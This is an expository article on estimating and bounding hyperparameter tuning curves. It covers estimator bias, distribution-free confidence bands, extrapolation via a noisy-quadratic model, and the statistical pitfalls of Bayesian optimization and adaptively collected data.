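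In simulated searches of fifty trials, the plug-in estimate was too low more often than too high, and the imbalance grew with n. Tang's group assumed that an unbiased estimator would be too low half the time, but an unbiased estimate only has to be correct on average. The highest of fifty draws from a normal distribution, for example, falls below its own average about 54% of the time.

More seriously, the plug-in estimate ranked the models wrongly in searches of 25 trials. The LSTM's true curve was above the MLP's at 20 to 25 trials, but the estimate, averaged over 5,000 simulated searches, put the MLP ahead. This is probably because the MLP's scores all lay between 0.72 and 0.82, while the LSTM's varied widely. Repeated draws lower the estimate more when scores vary more, so the bias is larger for the model family that is harder to tune. The smoothed LSTM scores in the simulation could exceed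 1, which is impossible for F1. Lourie and colleagues corrected this flaw when they reused the data. The proof that the plug-in estimator is biased does not depend on the simulation.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted the proof and replied that bias is only part of an estimator's error. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator that is slightly low but stable can therefore have a smaller mean squared error than one that is right on average but varies widely.

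Their paper also explains how the two estimators are related. Both count the possible selections of n trials from B. The plug-in estimator counts ordered selections in which a trial may repeat. The unbiased estimator allows no repeats, and its result is the same whether or not order counts. Counting unordered selections with repeats gives a new estimator, W. It counts each pair of different trials once, whereas the plug-in estimator counts it twice, once in each order. In the five-score example, a third of W's pairs therefore repeat a trial, and its estimate for n = 2 is only 0.770. The paper proves that W is at least as biased as the plug-in estimator.

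To compare the estimators' errors, Dodge and colleagues simulated 10,000 searches of 30 trials each, with scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.07. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, the estimator W had the lowest variance and the largest bias, and the plug-in estimator had the lowest mean squared error.

This ranking depends on the shape of the score distribution. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each search has five trials, the order reverses, with a mean squared error of about 0.020 for the unbiased estimator and 0.023 for the plug-in estimator. When scores follow a bell curve, the highest is sometimes far above the rest, so averaging it with lower scores makes the estimate more stable. Evenly spread scores have a fixed upper limit, and the highest is usually close to it, so averaging in lower scores mostly adds error.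 Real tuning scores could resemble either case.

In the 2021 paper's second experiment, Dodge's group measured how often each estimator led to the wrong conclusion about which of two models was better. They ran 100 random trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model on the film reviews. With all 100 trials, all three estimators ranked the network higher at every budget, and the group treated this as the correct answer. They then simulated smaller searches by drawing 15 to 30 trials from the results, 50,000 times for each size, and compared the models at n = B. The linear model came out ahead more often with the unbiased estimator than with the other two, so the group recommended the plug-in estimator.

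This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the unbiased estimate at n = B is the highest score, so the test compared the estimators where they differ most. The result is really a criticism of the common practice of ranking models by their best scores. Second, the paper is inconsistent about the right answer. Its appendix gives a best validation accuracy of 41.3% for the network and 42.7% for the linear model. The unbiased estimates at n = 100, using all 100 trials, would equal these numbers and put the linear model ahead, so either the appendix or the main text must be wrong.

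The experiment also gave both models the same number of trials. The bias matters more when the numbers differ, because the plug-in estimate for a given n rises, on average, as B grows. A laboratory that runs 100 trials will tend to report a higher expected best of ten than one that runs 20, even if both use the same model family and search distribution. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, rejected the plug-in estimate of pass@k for this reason. It found that the estimate was consistently too low, that the gap did not fully close even with more than five times as many attempts as k, and that results could look better simply because there were more attempts. It used the unbiased formula instead, which for pass or fail scores becomes 1 − C(B − c, k)/C(B, k), where c is the number of attempts that passed. If one of five attempts passes,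 the unbiased formula gives a pass@2 of 0.40 and the plug-in estimate gives 0.36.

That formula is still in use. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns that some researchers break its independence assumption by setting B to the number of tests run on a single program instead of the number of programs written independently. Walder and Karkhanis apply the same estimator to scores of any value and use it to train language models to raise the best score among several attempts.

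The unbiased estimator still has the disadvantage of higher variance. Walder and Karkhanis show that for pass@k its variance is approximately k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/B when B is large. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, fifty attempts give a standard error of about 0.04 for pass@1 and 0.14 for pass@5, whose true value is 0.41. A researcher who has run many more trials than the budget of interest can use either estimator, but one comparing searches of different sizes should use the unbiased one. Neither is reliable when n is close to B, because both then depend heavily on one or two of the highest scores.

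Lourie and colleagues drew 25 random trials of each model from the MLP and LSTM data. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 13 trials according to the unbiased estimator, and after 20 according to the plug-in estimator. They then drew another 25 trials of each model from the same data, and both estimators indicated that the LSTM never overtook the MLP.

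## Confidence bands and extrapolation for tuning curves

A researcher who had seen only one of the two MLP and LSTM samples would have reported a clear answer, with nothing in either estimator's output to make her doubt it. To judge how far to trust a tuning curve, she needs a confidence band, which consists of a lower and an upper curve, computed from her trials, that enclose the true curve with a stated probability. Lourie and colleagues drew such bands for both samples, and even at a confidence level of only 50%, the bands showed that 25 trials were too few to rank the models.

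Let n now stand for the number of trials the researcher has run, and k for the tuning budget she is asking about.

### Why the bootstrap fails for a best score

The bootstrap, which some researchers had used to estimate the curve itself, can also supply confidence intervals. A researcher recomputes her estimate on thousands of resamples, each as large as the original sample, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a 95% interval. This works well for averages, but the best score depends on the upper tail of F, and no resample can contain a score above the highest one observed.

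*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) gives a classic example from Bickel and Freedman (1981). Numbers are drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown limit, and the largest of n draws is used to estimate the limit. A fresh sample would almost certainly have a different largest value, but a bootstrap resample has the same largest value as the original with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which approaches 63% as n grows. The bootstrap therefore makes the maximum look much more stable than it is, and collecting more data does not fix this.

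Tang and colleagues proved that the error on a tuning curve grows with the budget. Suppose a researcher has 50 scores, and 2% of configurations would beat the best of them. The true value of F at that best score is 0.98, but she estimates it as 1 because she has seen nothing higher. For one trial the error is only 0.02. For a budget of n trials, both numbers are raised to the nth power, so the true value falls to 0.67 for 20 trials and 0.36 for 50, while the estimate stays at 1.

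Tang's group simulated 1,000 searches of 50 trials and built a 95% interval for each from 5,000 resamples. At a budget of 20 trials, the intervals contained the true expected best score only about 70% of the time. Lourie and colleagues repeated the test with 4,096 simulated searches and found that coverage fell sharply for both the unbiased and plug-in estimators. A rough calculation shows that coverage can be even lower at a budget of 50. An interval that can't extend above the highest observed score must miss the true value whenever that score is below the expected best of 50 trials. For normally distributed scores, this happens 54% of the time, so coverage can't exceed 46%.

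Horowitz describes drawing smaller samples without replacement as a remedy. This method's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and most tuning experiments are small.

### From a band for F to a band for the curve

Lourie's group used a method that starts with a band for F and involves no resampling. The band consists of a lower function L and an upper function U that satisfy L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y) simultaneously for all scores y with probability 1 − α, where α is the risk of error the researcher accepts (0.2 for 80% confidence).

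The best of k trials scores y or less with probability F(y)^k, so raising all three functions to the power k gives L(y)^k ≤ F(y)^k ≤ U(y)^k, a band for the distribution of the best score. The median best score is the y at which F(y)^k = 0.5, or equivalently F(y) = 0.5^(1/k). For one trial that is the median of F, for two trials the 71st percentile, and for ten trials the 93rd. The scores at which L and U reach 0.5^(1/k) are the edges of the tuning curve's band at k trials.

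In this last step, the lower edge of the band for F gives the upper edge of the band for the tuning curve, and vice versa. A lower F means that more configurations score above any given level, which raises the curve.

The simplest band for F comes from an inequality of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (DKW). It takes the fraction of observed scores at or below y and adds and subtracts the same width everywhere:

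ε = sqrt(ln(2/α) / (2n))

For 48 trials, ε is sqrt(2.303/96), or about 0.155, at 80% confidence, and 0.196 at 95% confidence. Halving the width takes four times as many trials.

For the five scores in the earlier example (0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.82), ε is 0.48 at 80% confidence.

| Budget k | Level F must reach | Estimated median best score | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
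| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

At the highest observed score, 0.82, the lower edge for F is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. This is high enough to give the tuning curve an informative upper edge for a budget of one trial but not for two. From the second trial on, the upper edge is 1.00, the highest possible accuracy. With 48 trials, the lower edge for F reaches 0.845, and the upper edge of the curve becomes uninformative after the fourth trial.

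### Narrower bands at the top of F

The 48 trials give a useful upper bound on the tuning curve only up to four trials, because the DKW band has constant width. The upper bound depends on how precisely the distribution function F is estimated near its top, where the estimate is much more precise than in the middle.

The reason is that the uncertainty about F depends on a score's rank. If scores have a continuous distribution, the value of F at a random score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F. The value of F at the i-th smallest of n scores is therefore distributed like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution. For 48 trials, F at the highest score averages 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while F at a middle score has a standard deviation of 0.07. The DKW band allows for an error of 0.155 at both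 scores. Its lower edge at the highest score is therefore 0.845, but the true value of F there is below 0.845 in only about one search in 3,000.

DeStefano and Learned-Miller, in *A Probabilistic Upper Bound on Differential Entropy*, confirmed this by simulation. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 numbers each from a known distribution and recorded where F fell outside the DKW band. Nearly all the violations came in the middle rather than at the ends. To make failures equally likely at every rank, they gave each ranked score its own interval from its Beta distribution. Each interval needs higher coverage than the band as a whole, because all of them must hold at once. They found that intervals with 99.9% coverage each held simultaneously 97% of the time.

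A third option, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) band, also has constant width but uses an exact calculation instead of the DKW inequality. It is only slightly narrower at 48 trials. Lourie's group published their method in opda, a free software library that offers all three bands and uses the Learned-Miller and DeStefano bands by default. The group also reduced the computation those bands need. The original procedure guesses a confidence level for the individual intervals, measures the joint coverage by simulation, and adjusts the guess. The newer one needs a single simulation with uniform random numbers, because the joint coverage is the same for every continuous F.

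An ordinary interval splits its risk of error equally between its two ends. For the highest score, this places half the risk on values of F very close to 1, where the Beta distribution is densest. Lourie's group instead used the shortest interval, which for the highest score runs from some limit l up to 1 and puts all the risk at the lower end. The resulting bands stay informative further along the curve.

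A short calculation shows how much further the upper edge of the curve stays informative. The highest of n scores lies below the l-quantile only if all n do, which has probability l^n. The upper edge is informative at step k as long as l^k is at least one half. For a fixed risk l^n, the largest such k is proportional to n. Lourie and colleagues found almost exact proportionality when they varied the number of DeBERTaV3 trials. Bounding the curve at 80% confidence took about 6.25 trials per step, so 48 trials bound nearly eight steps, about twice as many as with the DKW band. The calculation doesn't depend on the model, so the rule should hold for other models with continuous scores. However, it gives only the length of the informative stretch, and the band may still be wide within it.

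By this rule, 25 trials are enough to bound only the first four steps of a tuning curve. The LSTM appeared to overtake the MLP after 13 or 20 trials, and bounding both curves that far would have taken about 80 or 125 trials of each model. In the film-review comparison by Dodge and colleagues, the curves crossed at about ten trials, so bounding them to that point would have taken about 63 trials of each model instead of the 50 that were run.

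### Exact, simultaneous and distribution-free

Lourie's group claims that its median bands are exact, simultaneous and distribution-free. Exact means that an 80% band contains the true curve 80% of the time, even in small samples. A conservative band contains it more often than stated, and an asymptotic band reaches the stated rate only as the sample grows. Simultaneous means that the 80% applies to the entire curve at once. A pointwise band has 80% coverage at each budget separately, and usually misses the true curve somewhere. Distribution-free means that the method assumes no particular shape for F.

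Exactness depends on using the median. If k can be any positive number, including fractions, every level of F between 0 and 1 corresponds to the median best score at some budget, so the band for the curve fails if and only if the band for F fails. Coverage is slightly higher than stated if only whole numbers of trials are considered. Exactness also requires continuous scores, but accuracy on a finite validation set can take only finitely many values. The KS band is then conservative, and Lourie's group left open whether the Learned-Miller and DeStefano band is too.

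The mean curve is harder to bound, because the trials give little information about the rare scores above the highest one observed. With 48 trials, the lower edge for F is about 0.91 at the highest observed score, so up to 36% of the probability for the best of five trials could lie above it. The upper edge of the mean band has to place all of that probability at the highest possible score, so it is infinite if the metric has no upper limit. The median is also easier to interpret, because half of all searches with that budget do better and half do worse.

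To check the band's coverage, the group applied Tang's simulation method to its 1,024 trials each of DeBERTa and DeBERTaV3. It simulated 1,024 searches of 48 trials and counted how often the band contained the entire true curve. The rate matched the stated confidence at every level tested. All of this assumes i.i.d. scores.

### Comparing two bands

For its main demonstration, the group drew 48 trials of each model from the 1,024 and plotted median curves with 80% confidence bands. DeBERTaV3 reached high accuracy within two to six trials.

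They argue that requiring two bands never to overlap is too strict a test, and they tentatively propose three grades of evidence. The evidence is weak if one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if each band excludes the other's estimate, and strong if the bands do not overlap. Each condition has to hold over a substantial part of the curve. By this standard they found strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 beats DeBERTa, and they extended this conclusion to all budgets. The 48 trials support it only for the first seven or eight steps, after which the upper edge of DeBERTa's band rules out no value. The full 1,024 trials, which bound the curves for roughly the first 160 steps, gave largely the same result. DeBERTaV3's curve nearly levelled off after 12 to 24 trials, then rose slowly into the hundreds of trials.

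The grades are a rule of thumb without a stated error rate. If two searches are independent, their 80% bands both contain the true curves 64% of the time. A strong verdict for the wrong model requires at least one band to miss its true curve, so it happens at most 36% of the time. It probably happens much less often, because the miss must also be large and favor the wrong model.

The same method can test whether a hyperparameter is worth tuning. Lourie's group compared tuning the number of passes over the data, from one to four, with leaving it at the default of three. Since the two options require different amounts of training per trial, they multiplied the number of trials by the average number of passes. They found weak evidence that the default was better. A larger comparison, with 245 trials for each option, also favored the default, but the difference was small. opda's *Examples* recommend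 the same rescaling for models that take different amounts of compute to train, but warn that the band does not account for error in the average compute per trial, so the researcher needs a good estimate of it.

### The shape of the surface near its best point

A distribution-free band is informative only up to about n/6.25 trials. Lourie and colleagues (2025) extrapolate further by making an assumption about the best-performing end of F. This is the bottom of F in their work, because they use losses and error rates, where lower is better.

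Let g(x) be the average loss of configuration x over random seeds, and let y* be the lowest value of g, reached at x*. At a smooth minimum the slope is zero, so close to x* the surface is approximately a bowl:

g(x) ≈ y* + ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*)

The matrix H describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Some directions may be flat. For example, if the loss depended only on the product of two hyperparameters, a researcher could raise one and lower the other in proportion without changing the loss. The number of curved directions is d, the effective number of hyperparameters.

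The configurations with a loss of y or less form an ellipsoid around x*. Its radius in each curved direction is proportional to the square root of y − y*, so its volume is proportional to (y − y*)^(d/2). Over a small enough region, the search distribution is nearly uniform, and the probability of landing in the ellipsoid is proportional to its volume. Near the best loss, therefore:

F(y) ∝ (y − y*)^(d/2)

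The best of k trials typically lands where F is about 0.7/k. Setting the formula equal to this and solving for the gap gives y − y* proportional to k^(−2/d). If a single hyperparameter x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the loss is x², the median best loss is about 0.0045 after ten trials and 0.00005 after a hundred, close to the hundredfold improvement that the formula gives for d = 1. Halving the gap takes twice as many trials if d is 2, four times as many if d is 4, and eight times as many if d is 6. Hyperparameters that do not matter leave the rate unchanged, which is a quantitative form of Bergstra and Bengio's argument about low effective dimension.

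Lourie's group models the effect of the random seed by adding normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ everywhere near the optimum. The resulting distribution of scores, which they call the noisy quadratic, has four parameters: the best average loss y*, a second endpoint that measures how tightly scores cluster near y*, the effective number of hyperparameters d, and σ. Once the gap is smaller than σ, it no longer shrinks at the rate k^(−2/d), because further gains come largely from lucky seeds. The group measured a σ of 0.12 percentage points for its image classifier, ResNet18. With that much noise, the best of a hundred retrainings of one configuration would beat the average by about 0.3 points.

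### How well the form fits

The group trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings: Llama 33M, a small language model trained from scratch on web text; DeBERTaV3, using the trials from the earlier paper; and ResNet18. They fitted the noisy quadratic to the best scores and called the range where it fits the "asymptotic regime". In all three settings, the fitted distribution stayed inside the 95% distribution-free band.

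The fit covered between a third and more than half of the trials, rather than only a handful of the best configurations, so it described the tuning curve from the first or second trial onwards. Two further comparisons held the search distribution fixed and changed the architecture.

| Model | Hyperparameters tuned | Trials | Share of trials in the asymptotic regime | Estimated effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
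| Llama 33M | 6 | 1,024 | 44% | – |
| DeBERTa | 5 | 1,024 | 54% | 1 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 5 | 1,024 | 57% | 1 |
| ResNet18, full search | 8 | 1,024 | 34% | – |
| AlexNet | 7 | 512 | 18% | 2 |
| ResNet18, reduced search | 7 | 495 | 36% | 2 |
| ConvNext Tiny | 7 | 512 | 20% | 2 |

The effective number was far below the nominal one and did not change with the architecture, so the group suggested that it is mainly a property of the search space. The form also fitted ConvNext Tiny, although the model was trained too briefly to converge. Its best accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 82.1% in the paper that introduced the model.

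The group also used the eight ResNet18 configurations it retrained to test the assumption about noise. The scores of all but the worst were close to normally distributed. The standard deviation became constant at roughly the 37.5th percentile of configurations, counting from the worst, well before the asymptotic regime began.

Finding where the regime begins still requires judgement. The researcher fits the noisy quadratic at several thresholds and picks the loosest one at which the fit looks right, so two careful analysts could choose differently.

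### Extrapolating from 48 trials

To test whether a small search can predict a larger one, Lourie and colleagues drew 48 of the 1,024 trials for each of the three models, then chose a threshold and fitted the noisy quadratic using only those 48. Distribution-free bands at 80% confidence became uninformative after eight trials, as the 6.25k rule predicts. The bands from the fitted quadratic were tighter and extended past 48 trials.

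To build these bands, the group tried about two million combinations of three of the noisy quadratic distribution's parameters and kept the distributions compatible with the distribution-free band. If the true F lies inside the distribution-free band and has the assumed form, it is among the distributions kept, so the new band inherits the old one's coverage. This guarantee does not hold if the form is wrong. In the experiment, the fitted bands contained the true curve whenever the distribution-free bands did, though this is a modest test, with one sample of 48 trials per model. The group points out that at least one of three independent 80% bands will miss the true curve 48.8% of the time, so some misses were to be expected. The estimated curves were hardly better than before, and both methods erred in the same direction when the 48 trials were unrepresentative.

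The extrapolation has several conditions:

- The search space must contain the best configuration in its interior. A researcher who cuts off the learning rate too low will extrapolate towards the best loss inside her range.
- The surface must look like a bowl on the scale that she samples from. The group recommends a logarithmic scale for positive quantities such as the learning rate, and a logit scale, which stretches both ends of the range, for quantities bounded on both sides.
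- The noise must be small enough that lucky scores from outside the bowl do not mix with those inside it.
- The effective number of hyperparameters must be low. Random search itself breaks down otherwise.

The group's formal proof assumes a single best point and a surface that curves in every direction, but the result still holds if these assumptions are relaxed somewhat. Several equally good optima only require adding their ellipsoids together, and flat directions drop out of the calculation. The group compares the noisy quadratic to the normal distribution, which arises under many different conditions, and advises checking the fit in each case.

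### Larger models have fewer effective hyperparameters

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that the effective number fell to one as the models grew. The earlier comparison of image classifiers may have shown no change because it covered a much narrower range of sizes (ResNet18 has 12 million parameters and ConvNext Tiny has 29 million).

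Good configurations also became more common as models grew. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. By the calculation that gave 59 trials for the best 5%, a researcher needs 37 trials to be 95% sure of finding such a configuration for the small model and 10 for the larger one. Giving every model the same number of trials therefore favours the larger models, unless that number is also enough for the small ones.

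Too little tuning can even hide a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. With 4 configurations per model size, the group could not see a scaling law in its small models, and with 16 the law was still too noisy to estimate. It emerged at 64 and became accurate at 256.

The group then used the noisy quadratic to check whether the search had been thorough enough in a comparison of two versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Pre-norm transformers rescale the signal before each layer's computation, and post-norm transformers rescale it afterwards. The pre-norm scores readily fit the expected form, but only the very best post-norm scores did, even though post-norm had received 511 trials at the smallest size and pre-norm 128. The group took this as a sign that post-norm is harder to tune.

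Pre-norm also had the lower loss for the same amount of compute over the range of sizes tested. Beyond that range, pre-norm stays ahead if both versions are assumed to have the same remaining loss with unlimited data and parameters, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if each has its own. The group put little weight on the second result because estimates of the remaining loss varied greatly between independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, even where the fitted laws agreed closely near the data.

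## How adaptive tuning makes each score depend on earlier ones

The estimators, bands and extrapolations described so far all require i.i.d. scores. Bayesian optimization doesn't produce i.i.d. scores, because the program uses each score to decide which hyperparameters to try next.

### One round of Bayesian optimization

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes a method for problems with at most about twenty hyperparameters, where each trial takes so much time or money that only a few hundred can be run. The method starts with a few random or evenly spread trials, then repeats a four-step cycle.

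The program first fits its statistical model, called a surrogate, to the scores so far. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the scores of all configurations as jointly normal and gives nearby configurations a high correlation. Suppose that before any trial the surrogate expects a score of m everywhere, with standard deviation s. After one trial with score y₁, its prediction for a configuration x whose score has correlation r with the first is:

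μ(x) = m + r (y₁ − m), σ(x) = s × sqrt(1 − r²)

The program then computes the expected improvement of each candidate, the average amount by which its score would exceed the best so far, counting a lower score as zero. For a normal prediction, *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the closed form:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − y_best) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), where z = (μ(x) − y_best) / σ(x)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is its density at z. The first term rewards a high prediction, and the second rewards uncertainty. In the third step, the program trains the model with the configuration that has the highest expected improvement. Finally, it adds the new score to the record and repeats the cycle.

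Suppose m is 0.7 and s is 0.1, and the program must choose between a near configuration (correlation 0.9 with the first) and a distant one (correlation 0.3).

| First score | Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Near | 0.88 | 0.044 | **0.009** |
| 0.9 | Distant | 0.76 | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | Near | 0.61 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | Distant | 0.67 | 0.095 | **0.083** |

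If the first score is 0.9, the program next tries hyperparameters close to the first ones, and if it is 0.6, it tries ones farther away. The second score therefore comes from a different part of the search space in each case, even though the model family is the same.

The formula assumes that repeating a configuration would give the same score, so configurations already tried have an expected improvement of zero. Frazier also derives an extended version for scores that vary with the random seed.

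### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

A Gaussian process predicts the score from the configuration. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* introduced in 2011, models which configurations are likely given a good score. The "tree" refers to hyperparameters that exist only for some values of others, such as the width of a third layer in a network that may have only two.

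In the 2011 experiments, TPE began with 30 random trials. In each later round, the program split the trials so far into the best 15% and the rest (6 and 34 after 40 trials, for example). It placed a small bell curve around each configuration in the best group and mixed these curves with the original search distribution to form a density l(x). It built a second density, g(x), from the other trials in the same way. It then drew 100 candidates from l(x) and trained a model with the one that had the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).

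Bayes' rule explains the ratio. If γ is the share of trials in the good group, the chance that a candidate belongs there is:

γ l(x) / (γ l(x) + (1 − γ) g(x))

With γ = 0.15, a candidate has a 15% chance of belonging to the good group if l equals g, and a 64% chance if l is ten times g. TPE assumes that scores within the good group follow the same distribution whatever the configuration, so a candidate's expected improvement is this chance multiplied by a constant. Expected improvement and the probability of improvement are therefore equivalent in TPE, as *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) notes.

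The boundary of the good group also depends on earlier scores. *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* (2020) notes that optimization biases the observed scores heavily towards good values. A score that counted as good after 30 trials may therefore not count as good after 100.

The random trials that an adaptive search starts with are still i.i.d., so a researcher can analyse them as a small random search. By the rule of 6.25 trials per step, 30 of them would bound nearly five steps of a tuning curve at 80% confidence. The TPE sampler in Optuna, a tuning package, runs only ten random trials by default, which is enough to bound just the first step.

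### From a product to a chain

Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization*, write a tuner as a function A that takes the history of configurations and scores and returns the next configuration. Let H(t) be the history before trial t. The probability of a whole search run is then a product of 2n factors, two for each trial:

p(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) = product over t of q(x_t | H(t)) × p(y_t | x_t)

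The factor p(y_t | x_t) is the probability of a score given the configuration. The model family determines this factor, which doesn't depend on earlier trials because training starts afresh each time. The factor q(x_t | H(t)) is the tuner's probability of choosing a configuration given the history, and all dependence between trials comes from it. Random search draws every configuration from the same distribution regardless of the history, so the scores are i.i.d.

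Under adaptive tuning, the probability that the best of n scores is y or less becomes a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(best of n ≤ y) = P(Y₁ ≤ y) × P(Y₂ ≤ y | Y₁ ≤ y) × … × P(Yₙ ≤ y | all earlier scores ≤ y)

If the first configuration came from the search distribution, the first factor is F(y). Later factors can be larger or smaller than F(y), depending on how the tuner chooses configurations after low scores, so the product need not equal F(y)^n.

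An adaptive tuner's choices can even depend on how fast the machines run. The 2011 experiments ran several trials at once, and the Gaussian-process tuner temporarily used the average score so far as the score for each unfinished trial. A different number of machines would have led to different choices. TPE could also go outside the bounds of the random search, so it could try configurations that the search distribution would never have produced.

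### Two families that random search cannot tell apart

Model families P and Q each have a search space with two regions. A random trial is equally likely to land in either region, and then equally likely to return either of that region's two scores. P's regions contain the scores {0.5, 0.7} and {0.6, 0.9}, and Q's contain {0.5, 0.6} and {0.7, 0.9}.

In both families, one random trial gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 with probability 1/4 each, so their score distributions and tuning curves are identical. With two random trials, the probability of getting the best score, 0.9, is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375.

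Suppose a tuner picks its first region at random, stays there if the score is at least 0.7, and otherwise switches. This is a crude version of what the Gaussian process did in the earlier example.

| First score | P: next region | P: chance of 0.9 within two trials | Q: next region | Q: chance of 0.9 within two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | {0.6, 0.9} | 0.5 | {0.7, 0.9} | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | {0.5, 0.7} | 0 | {0.7, 0.9} | 0.5 |
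| 0.7 | {0.5, 0.7} | 0 | {0.7, 0.9} | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | {0.6, 0.9} | 1 | {0.7, 0.9} | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.375** | | **0.625** |

The rule does worse than random search on P, where a good score is a poor guide to the scores near it. The score of 0.7 lies next to 0.5 and keeps the tuner away from 0.9. The rule does better than random search on Q because the good scores lie together.

P breaks the i.i.d. condition because its second score depends on the first. The second score still takes each of the four values with probability 1/4, but 0.9 can never follow 0.7. In Q, the second score is 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability whatever the first score was, so the two scores are independent but have different distributions. The chance of missing 0.9 twice is 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.625 for P and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for Q, while the formula for i.i.d. draws gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for both.

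Q's advantage is real for anyone who tunes with this rule, but it disappears if the tuner instead stays after any score of at least 0.6, because both families then have a 0.5 chance of finding 0.9 in two trials. An adaptive comparison therefore ranks combinations of model family and tuner, and a small change to the tuner's settings can change the result.

### What the record of one run can support

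The average score of a random search estimates the mean of F, which is 0.675 for both P and Q. Under the adaptive rule, the expected average for Q is 0.675 after one trial, 0.738 after two and 0.758 after three, and it approaches 0.8 as the run continues. This average depends on the length of the run and the behaviour of the tuner, so it doesn't estimate any fixed property of Q.

Shuffling the scores fails for a simpler reason. A run can score 0.5 and then 0.9 in both families, but the reverse order is impossible because after scoring 0.9 the tuner stays in a region that does not contain 0.5. Drawing subsets of the record to estimate a tuning curve also ignores the order, and collecting more runs doesn't correct the error. Pooling the scores of many two-trial adaptive runs on Q and applying the plug-in formula for two trials gives an estimated 0.61 chance of finding 0.9. The true chance is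 0.625 for the adaptive rule and 0.44 for random search. For P, the same calculation gives 0.44, but the adaptive rule's true chance is 0.375.

Researchers also use tuning records to learn which hyperparameters matter, often with partial dependence plots. These plots show the score a surrogate model predicts for each value of one hyperparameter, averaged over all values of the others. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, showed that the plots can be misleading after Bayesian optimization. The optimizer samples mostly from promising regions, so the surrogate is inaccurate elsewhere, but the plot weights all regions equally.

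They demonstrated the problem on a mathematical test function, whose true effects they could calculate. When they set the optimizer to give little weight to uncertainty, its trials clustered, and the surrogate's predictions were inaccurate and uncertain in areas with few trials. They recommend adding confidence bands to the plots and dividing the search space into regions, so that readers can see where the surrogate is reliable. *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (2022) changes the optimizer instead, so that it also chooses trials to measure the hyperparameters' effects. On a deep-learning benchmark, this did not significantly reduce the quality of the configurations found.

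According to Google's advice on tuning, a researcher should probably widen the search space if the best trial of an evenly spread search lies at the edge of the space. After an adaptive search, the same result is weaker evidence for widening, because some unlucky early trials may have led the optimizer away from an equally good area in the middle. A researcher can also re-rank the trials of a non-adaptive search by another measure, such as the final validation error instead of the lowest error during training. An adaptive search may contain few trials that do well on the new measure, because the tuner chose them to do well on the original one.

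The sequence of best scores so far remains a valid summary under adaptive tuning, because it records what the tuner achieved at each budget. But it is only one random draw from the sequences this tuner could have produced on this model family, so a researcher has to repeat the whole search to estimate how much the results vary.

### Averages from adaptively collected data

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem called the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In tuning, an arm could be a region of the search space, or a single configuration that the researcher retrains with new seeds.

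Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that if the gambler tends to return to arms that have paid well, the mean payout recorded for each arm is on average too low. This happens because an arm that starts with a lucky payout gets more tries, which pull its mean back towards its true value, while an arm that starts with an unlucky one gets few further tries, so its mean stays low.

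In their smallest example, two arms pay 1 or 0. The gambler tries each once and then retries the one that did better, choosing the first if they tie. If both arms pay 1 half the time, each arm's recorded mean is 0.4375 on average, instead of 0.5. Average scores in family P also fall below the true means. In runs that visit the region {0.5, 0.7}, its average score is 0.583, although its true mean is 0.6. For {0.6, 0.9}, the average is 0.725 and the true mean is 0.75.

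The bias can persist in a long search. In Nie and colleagues' simulations, a greedy rule, which always tries the arm with the highest average so far, sometimes settled on an inferior arm. This can happen only if the best arm's results were unluckily low, so its average stayed biased. A rule that also favoured little-tried arms found the best arm, and the bias in that arm's average soon vanished.

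Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, considered this result misleading for practitioners because it covers only an arm and a stopping time fixed in advance. Researchers usually report the arm that did best, and may stop when they see a good result. Both habits push the reported average up, so the overall bias can be positive or negative. If K configurations are equally good and their scores differ only by standard normal noise, the highest score exceeds the true mean by roughly the square root of 2 ln K when K is large. In a tuning record, neglected configurations will tend to look worse than they are, while the winner may look better than it is.

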